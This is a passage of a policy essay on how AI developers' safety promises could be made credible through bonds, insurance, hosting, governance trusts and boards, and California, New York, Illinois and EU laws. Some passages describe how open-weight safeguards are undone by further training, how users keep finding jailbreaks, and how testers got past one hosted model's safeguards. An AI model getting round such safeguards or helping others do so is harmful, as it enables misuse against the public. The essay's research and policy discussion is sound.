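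But researchers could measure the chemical industry's failure only because the law required factories to report their toxic emissions every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable public record of how well AI companies protect their weights or how often people get past their filters, so a careless developer can keep as good a reputation as a careful one.

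Reputation also works best when failures are frequent and small enough for people to learn from them. A factory that neglects its filters pollutes the river this year, and its neighbours can complain before next year. An AI company might leave out an important safeguard for several years without any visible harm, and keep its reputation until a disaster happened. The public might then punish it severely, but too late for the victims, and a company that thought a disaster unlikely would have given that punishment little weight when deciding to release the model.

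## Leasing, bonds and other ways to put the promiser's money at risk

Companies that missed their climate targets generally lost nothing, because hardly anyone reacted. A company that has put its own property at risk can lose it even if the public isn't paying attention. A monopolist who leases her product takes this kind of risk because she still owns every unit, so a later price cut costs her money on each one.

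An AI company would be in a similar position if it held something that lost value whenever it lowered its safety standard. A deposit or a cheap insurance policy could serve this purpose as a model would, as long as someone other than the company decides whether it has kept its word.

| Arrangement | What the company can lose | What triggers the loss | Who judges | Use for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
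| **Forfeitable bond** | A deposit with a third party | A breach of written terms | An arbitrator or auditor | Proposed |
| **Liability and insurance** | Damages, or a low premium | Harm, or weaker safeguards | A court, or the insurer | In use, but insurers are retreating |
| **Customer contracts** | Refunds or future sales | A weaker standard | The customer, then a court | Possible now; most terms are private |
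| **Staged investment** | The next instalment | A missed safety condition | Investors | Possible now; most terms are private |
| **Expiring permit** | Permission to go on offering a model | The expiry date | Whoever renews the permit | Mainly an idea |

### How large a bond would have to be

A company that posts a bond gets its money back if it keeps its promise and forfeits it otherwise. In the basic example, waiting for the late safeguard costs the company 30 and breaking the promise costs it 12.5, so the bond has to make up the difference of 17.5. A bond of that size is just enough if forfeiture is certain, but if only half of all breaches are detected, the bond must be 35.

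Posting a bond costs much less than losing it, but the company gives up what it could have earned on the money. Suppose the deposit earns 4 per cent a year and the company could earn 10 per cent by investing the money in its business. A bond of 35 then costs about 2.1 a year. A credible promise is worth 4 to this company, so it would post the bond for one year but not for two, unless being believed brought new benefits in the second year.

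The bond can also become too small. If the cost of waiting rises from 30 to 45, the company needs a bond of 65 instead of 35. AI companies' sales have grown so quickly that a fixed bond might be too small within months. A bond set as a share of revenue would probably stay large enough for longer.

The largest developers could afford such a bond. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, and the sale raised another $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If waiting cost such a company $10 billion and everything else in the example grew in proportion, the bond would be just under $12 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

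A big advantage of a bond over a safety framework is that the company can't rewrite the terms alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes commitment devices that one party can set up alone from those, such as contracts, that need the consent of several. A company with a bond could still publish a weaker framework, but whether it got its deposit back would depend on the old text until the other party agreed to a change.

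That party must therefore be hard to persuade. Customers who want the new model would be a poor choice, because they might agree to waive the penalty. A campaign group that received the forfeited money would also be a poor choice, because it would gain by finding a breach. The money should probably go to a charity that has no part in the decision.

There is no well-known example of an AI developer posting a bond for its safety promises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes similar devices for AI agents, including escrow and smart contracts, which are programs that pay out automatically when certain conditions hold. It suggests that if agents one day run AI companies, they could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, as long as others do the same. A smart contract would remove the need to trust whoever holds the money, but someone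 would still have the harder job of telling the program whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### Why nobody would post a bond on a vague threshold

An honest company can lose its bond to a mistaken ruling. Suppose the judge rules that the company broke its promise in 50% of cases where it did and 10% of cases where it didn't. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of forfeiture by only 40 percentage points, so the bond has to be about 44 to make the company wait. A company that always keeps its promises would expect to lose 10% of that, or 4.4, which is more than the 4 it gains from being believed, so it would refuse to post the bond.

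If the judge wrongly found a breach only one time in fifty, the bond could be about 36, and an honest company would expect to lose about 0.7. Clear wording therefore matters more for a bond than for a framework with no money behind it. A company can agree to keep its remaining risk "acceptable" when it decides what that word means, but staking $12 billion on a judge's interpretation would be reckless.

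xAI's old limit on lying would have been clear enough, and the company would have lost its deposit within a week. But companies will most readily post bonds on whatever is easiest to measure, and the most important risks are often hard to measure.

A bond could instead depend on whether the company follows a procedure. The company might forfeit its deposit if it weakened a duty without 90 days' notice, or released a model before a named outside expert had approved the safeguards. The expert would still face a difficult judgement, but whoever decided on forfeiture would only need to check for a signature and a date. The deposit would also give the developer no extra reason to play down an ambiguous test result.

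### Liability and insurance

In the basic example, releasing the model without its safeguard causes strangers an expected harm of 100. The company would wait if courts made it pay for 17.5 per cent of that harm. Liability looks promising, and unlike a bond, it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which safeguards are good enough.

Liability works badly for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth 500 takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 of harm. The expected harm is 100, but the disaster would bankrupt the company, so its expected payment is only 0.5. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it little reason to avoid the risk.

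Insurance could make the company pay before anyone gets hurt. An insurer that inspected the safeguards and raised the premium by 17.5 when the company dropped one would make it wait. But if the premium stays the same whatever the company does, insurance increases the temptation to drop safeguards, because the insurer pays for harm that the company would otherwise have paid for.

Insurers seem to be moving away from AI risks instead of learning to price them. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Between those two reports, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation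 and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four government measures to help build an AI insurance market.

An insurer that excludes AI gives no discount for better safeguards. The exclusions could still help, since a business that has lost its cover has more reason to ask what its AI supplier does about safety. But the business may buy less AI instead, which is Allen's worry.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The lack of expertise is probably the bigger obstacle to using insurance as a commitment device. Insurers could cap their payouts and still charge careless developers more, but only if they could tell which developers were careless.

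The filing also shows that Anthropic carries a good deal of risk itself. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay for other parties' losses without limit. A company that bears such losses has a reason to prevent them. But an indemnity protects only the parties named in it, who are unlikely to include victims of a biological attack.

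Ball (2025) proposes rewarding certified developers with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part. A developer could lose this valuable protection by lowering its standards, so the arrangement resembles a lease. But certified developers would no longer pay for customers' misuse, so the public would depend almost entirely on how strict the certifiers were. The protection would also be worth little to a company that didn't expect to lose in court.

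### Customers, investors and permits

A monopolist can reassure early buyers by promising a refund if the price later falls. An AI company could similarly promise its customers a refund, or the right to cancel a long contract, if it weakened its safety framework. If customers paid 70 a year under such contracts, a 25% refund would be 17.5.

The company could owe customers a payment if it published a weaker version of its safety commitments, which they could see without having to prove that any model is dangerous. The contract would have to name the duties it protected, such as the duty to hold back a model, so that the company could still replace a faulty test without paying every customer. Companies are free to offer such terms now, and some may already do so without the public knowing, because large customers' contracts are rarely made public.

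However, customers can't be relied on to protect other people's safety. A bank whose supplier releases a model early gets a better product sooner, and might give up its refund in return for a discount. Even government departments, which act for the public, don't always do better. The Pentagon, for example, used its bargaining power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic.

Investors could also hold a company to its word by paying in instalments, as venture capitalists often do with young companies. If the next instalment depended on having safeguards ready, the company would stand to lose money just when it was most tempted to go ahead without them. But the investors would decide whether to enforce the condition, and they gain more than almost anyone from a prompt launch. They also lose this power once a company has plenty of cash. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November,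 for example, can sell them but can't ask for their money back.

Shares might work better as a penalty for the people in charge. Writing about exchange rates, Obstfeld argued that a fee for breaking a promise must fall on whoever decides to break it. Executives who couldn't sell their shares for several years would lose a lot if a disaster ruined the company after a careless release. But they would also lose if investors disliked a delay, so locked-up shares alone might push them towards launching. A bond made up of some of those shares would target broken promises more precisely, because the executives would forfeit it only if they broke the promise.

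A one-year permit requires the company to show by a certain date that its safeguards still work, or else stop offering the model. If the permit were permanent, an official would have to discover that the safeguards no longer worked and then act. Expiring permits suit AI safeguards, which can weaken without anyone changing them because users keep discovering new jailbreaks.

By the time a permit comes up for renewal, hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, and refusing to renew it would hurt them. Officials would then be in the same position as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example once people have built houses on the flood plain, and they might renew permits automatically. Short permits would help a little, because fewer people would rely on a model before its first review.

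### Hosting and leasing

A permit's expiry only has an effect if someone can withdraw the model. Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's computers and customers send it requests. In 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has then lost control.

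Hosting a model resembles leasing it, while publishing its weights resembles selling it. A host can offer different users different versions of a model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra in September 2026 but restricted its full hacking abilities to a limited group of testers. OpenAI could cut off any tester who misused them.

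A company that hosts its own model can relax its safeguards as easily as it can tighten them. It can switch off a filter overnight, and its customers may never know. A monopolist who leases her product can also cut her price whenever she likes, but she doesn't because she would lose money. A host that drops a filter may save money, because the filter uses computing power and annoys customers by blocking harmless requests, while most of the people it protects are strangers to the company. Hosting therefore gives a company control over its model, but the incentive to use that control well has to come from something else, such as liability or a bond.

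If the developer publishes the weights, it can't later weaken the safeguards in copies that other people have downloaded. That makes publishing the firmer commitment in one respect, but it protects nobody, because those people can weaken the safeguards themselves.

A developer can attach a licence to published weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, requires some businesses that sell access to its model Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, and larger ones to display its brand. These conditions protect Moonshot's income. Similar safety conditions would be harder to enforce, because a criminal with a copy on a rented server is harder for a court to find than a large hosting business.

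Anyone who wants to hold an open-weight developer to a safety promise must therefore do so before release. Losing a bond could punish the developer afterwards, but it couldn't bring the weights back. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. The institute had estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones.

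### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a safety decision of this kind in October 2026, shortly before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in two late stages. For the open release, Moonshot removed that material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

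It then measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. K3 had managed only 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training would have added.

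Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, which few developers have done. It may not have given up much, since the released model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, almost level with the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The result also suggests that hacking ability is hard to separate from programming ability, so a developer that wanted a really harmless model might have to accept one that is worse at programming.

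The company says it aims to keep open models from extending what AI can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can check a rule like this by testing the models, which makes it better than a promise to keep risk acceptable. But the rule sets no fixed limit, so it permits more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. It also treats an ability as equally risky in open and closed models, even though the developer of a closed model can block requests and ban users.

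The decision commits Moonshot for only one release. Moonshot knows how to train the stronger version and has staked nothing it would lose by publishing one later.

### How far others can undo the cuts

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who have a model's weights can undo existing safeguards within a few hundred steps of extra training. To keep dangerous material out from the start, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that excluded documents related to biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of extra training on such documents, totalling 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and seemed no worse at anything else.

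These models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and, as a second layer of protection, interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at one subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and measured how much medical text an attacker would need before the model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with both protections. A common method of making a model forget a subject after training raised the figure only to 0.15 million.

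This is a twentyfold improvement over filtering, and the advantage grew with model size. But the attacker still needed only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training. The model's answers to medical questions recovered more slowly than its predictions of medical text, which may be the more important result for misuse.

Moonshot's cuts are probably easier to undo than either of these. Moonshot removed material late in training, from a model whose earlier version was already public, and the material was more practice in a skill than a body of facts. Someone with a good set of hacking exercises could supply the missing practice. K3.1 Pro is about 400 times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so training it is too expensive for most criminals, but not for a government or a large company. Many attackers wouldn't bother to undo the cuts, since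 a model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time is already very useful to them.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how dangerous attackers might make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in August 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High level of the company's framework. A safety promise about open weights should cover the version trained to be more dangerous, because a hostile user can build it and the developer can't stop them after release.

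## Boards, trusts and charters

A bond makes it expensive for managers to release a model too early, but the managers still decide. A company can instead give someone else the power to block a release. In the basic example, the managers release the model because waiting would cost the company more than breaking its promise. A trustee with no shares and a duty to the public can compare the 30 that waiting would cost with the 100 of expected harm to strangers, and block the release.

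The founders have to choose this person early, while they still want someone to restrain them. The news agency Reuters did so when it sold shares to the public in 1984. It gave one special share to a body of trustees, who could use it to protect the agency's independence, and its rules barred any shareholder from owning 15 per cent or more. In 2007 the Thomson family's company offered to buy Reuters, and the trustees agreed to let the family own more than half of the merged business. Their chairman argued that the trust's principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive. Anthropic gave a rather similar argument for withdrawing its promise to pause.

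How well a veto works depends on who appoints its holder, what information the holder gets, what the holder can block and who can abolish the post. A weakness in any one of these can make the veto useless. For example, a trustee with the right to block a release can't use it if she learns about the release only after it has happened.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it owns a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. So no member of the public can sue the trustees for neglecting their duty, as a beneficiary could.

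According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers can't simply replace a trustee they object to. There may be other rules about appointments. When the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's charter in October for *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement was not public, nor was a voting agreement that might limit whom the Trust can put on the board.

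Only one of the original five trustees, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still on the Trust in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. The first group included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, but none of the current four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Even if the trustees are excellent judges of character, they may need help to assess whether a model's safeguards work.

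Anthropic's trustees often get information late. The company's charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report and decide what to develop or release before telling the board and the Trust.

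The Trust can block very little directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's share filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Version 3.0 gave the Trust and the board a veto over Risk Reports, but it applies only when the danger from rivals' models plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major. Presumably the two officers do, and they can avoid the extra approvals by deciding that it isn't. Risk Reports also don't come out with each new model, so the trustees might be asked to approve the reasoning for a model that customers have used for weeks.

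Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trustees some of the technical help they lacked. They can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. This power may already matter, because it is unclear whether Anthropic's own duty to arrange a review applies. The company declared its research threshold met in November without naming a model that had crossed it. The Trust can request a review either way. However, the reviewers can only comment, and they have 30 days to do so, by which time the company may have gone ahead.

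The Trust's real power is over the board, where its appointees have held a majority only briefly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving the Trust's appointees four of the seven seats. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. The vacancy left three directors on each side and let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

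Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of its stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Its share sale then changed who those stockholders were. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

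This structure protects Anthropic from its investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. A hedge fund that wanted faster launches could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote. But the company's own leaders proposed withdrawing the pause commitment. The Trust may restrain later managers more effectively, because its share doesn't expire, whereas the founders' share does once the group has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

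### Who approved version 3.0

Under the rules in force in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust. Version 3.0, which withdrew the promise to pause, therefore needed the board's approval, but the trustees could only advise on it.

They couldn't count on the board either. Directors chosen by the Trust held at most half of the seats when version 3.0 took effect and became a majority seven weeks later. The policy's changelog doesn't record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected.

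The same rule still applies. Anthropic could strengthen it by requiring the Trust's consent before weakening any duty to hold back a model, while leaving the board free to approve better tests. The trustees might have consented in February, as the Reuters trustees did in 2007, but the company would have had to persuade people who gained nothing from an early launch.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

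OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a business that the non-profit's board controlled. By 2023 the board had an unusually strong legal position. It could dismiss the chief executive, nobody else could dismiss its six members, and most of them owned no shares in the business. But the board was poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the six, later said that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

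On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal looked doubtful without Altman. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

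A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development, so it did not test a safety promise. But it does show that a board's legal power has little effect if staff refuse to accept its use. Dismissal was the board's only tool, and it was a very blunt one that forced every employee to take sides at once. Staff would probably have accepted a three-week delay to one model more easily.

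Anthropic's trustees have much the same power. To stop a release against the managers' wishes, they would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with others willing to overrule the chief executive.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. Because the non-profit is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could go to court to protect its purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. That October, the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead with conditions.

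The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

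The committee's veto is stronger than any power Anthropic's trustees have, because it applies to a particular release and public officials are watching the people who might abolish it. Its weak point is appointments, because almost all of the foundation's other directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release, citing confidentiality.

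OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is much weaker, since it only advises the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the chief executive's power to overrule the group. That would help, although the chief executive would still choose its members. As a smaller reform, OpenAI could automatically notify Kolter's committee each time the chief executive overrules the group. The committee can already ask for this information, but it has to know there is a decision to ask about.

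| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints members** | The trustees themselves | The foundation's board | The chief executive |
| **Information** | Briefings and Risk Reports, usually after the decision | Can demand reports; its chair attends company board meetings | Test results before the decision |
| **What it can block** | Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' conduct | Any release | Nothing |
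| **Who can abolish it** | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The foundation, after warning the attorneys general | The chief executive, unless the board objects |

Google DeepMind isn't in the table because too little is public about its governance. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which of DeepMind's internal bodies, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Such a body may exist, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe DeepMind's promises if they don't know about it. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

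### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's for-profit arm. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors of an ordinary corporation who turn down money for the public's sake may face a lawsuit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so high that the directors had a duty to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

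Few people can make the directors use that freedom. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 2 per cent would be $30 billion, but a moderately rich investor could meet the $2 million threshold for a listed company. Winning would be much harder, because the directors are protected if they were well informed, had no personal conflict of interest and didn't make a choice that no sensible person would approve.

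A board could therefore defend a decision to delay a model for a year against angry shareholders, but it could defend a refusal to delay just as well. The form allows a company to keep an expensive promise but does not legally require it to. People harmed by a model can bring an ordinary claim for damages, but the company's public purpose does not give its directors a legal duty to them.

OpenAI has a public enforcer that Anthropic lacks, because state attorneys general can act to protect the charity that controls OpenAI. A public benefit corporation can give up that status. xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, did so in 2024 without announcing it, and the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

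### Staff who report a breach

Directors and trustees often depend on employees to tell them that something is wrong. Staff who use Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel can choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach that seriously affects safety, but telling the public is optional. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a process for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

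The Responsible Scaling Officer has too many jobs. The officer interprets the policy, approves releases under it, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The policy does require that complaints also go to someone who doesn't report to the officer, but it doesn't name the trustees as recipients. Adding them would be easy, and it would give the Trust information that hasn't first passed through management.

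Employees must also be free to speak after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares already earned by those who refused. It dropped these terms after journalists exposed them. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

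Protection from retaliation is harder to guarantee, because a company and a former employee may disagree about why the employee lost the job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Some employees also have legal protection, but a company's own reporting channel can cover breaches of promises that no law requires it to keep.

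### Whether insiders can say no

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that insiders share the company's financial interests. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each of Anthropic's founders holds shares worth about $21 billion at the expected valuation. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of this, but the charities will also get more if the share price rises. Employees usually own shares too, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly defeated directors who owned none.

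Managers can also bypass a veto. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Microsoft confirmed this only in 2024.

Still, even internal bodies with little formal power sometimes change decisions. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, appointed a board of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a mass shooting at a Texas school, the chief executive announced plans for the drones anyway. Nine of the twelve experts resigned, and Axon paused the project.

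The Axon experts stopped a product for a time without any power to block it, whereas OpenAI's directors had every legal power and lost within a week. The experts objected to a specific plan, gave their reasons in public and didn't need the staff to follow them. Anthropic's trustees could do the same if the company went ahead with a release they thought reckless, unless their unpublished agreement prevents them from resigning and explaining why.

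## Laws and outside auditors

An expert who resigns in protest can embarrass a company, but a regulator may be able to fine it or make it change a model. How much a law helps make a safety promise credible depends on what the law requires. It can set a standard that every company must meet, whatever the company promised, require each company to follow the framework it wrote for itself, or only require companies to disclose what they are doing. California, New York and Illinois require companies both to disclose what they are doing and to follow their own frameworks. Only the European Union comes close to setting a standard for every company.

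### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

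The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set thresholds or name safeguards. It requires a company to keep the commitments it writes, such as pausing at a certain threshold, but a company that writes only that it will consider appropriate measures just has to consider them.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains nearly the same duties as California's SB 53, but companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and ask companies to publish more information.

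Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the framework and audit requirements don't take effect until 2028. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge their models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, whether or not they have promised to. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to keep its framework "state-of-the-art" and state in advance which risks it will accept. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before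 putting it on the market.

Companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they don't make the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it meets them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks since 2 August 2026.

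| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework | Keep the risk of large-scale harm acceptable |
| **Starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Changing a framework** | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Record how and why it changed; keep it state-of-the-art |
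| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Annual audit | AI Office can test models |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

### If a company lowers its standard before a release

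Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model unless the model's filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Its new model's filters stop only 85 per cent. On 1 March the company lowers the requirement to 80 per cent and publishes its reasons, and on 2 March it releases the model.

This would be legal in California. The company must give a justification for the change, but the law doesn't require a good one. The attorney general could act if the justification was misleading, for instance if it cited research that the company had never done. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release, but it has 30 days to publish the new framework, so it could probably release the model before explaining the change.

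If the company had released the model on 28 February, a day before changing its framework, it would have broken the law. SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a company to violate its own standard but not much harder to change it, which gives a company that expects to miss its standard an extra reason to lower it first.

New York's law would also allow the release, although the new office might use its rule-making power to ask for earlier notice of changes. In Illinois, an auditor would eventually check whether the company had followed its framework. If the company had applied the 80 per cent rule since adopting it, the auditor would have no breach to report.

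The European AI Office could object to the lower standard itself. If other developers' filters were stopping 95 per cent of dangerous requests, the company would have trouble arguing that 80 per cent was state-of-the-art, and the AI Office could require better filters. The Code also calls for companies to forecast when their models will reach each new level of risk. If the company had predicted in its framework that it would build such a model that spring, it could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

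The AI Office has little experience using these powers and does not appear to have fined a developer under them yet. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. When the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter finished in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and pay enough to attract leading specialists. A company could also avoid the AI Office for a time by releasing a model everywhere except Europe.

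### The complaint against OpenAI, and thinner frameworks

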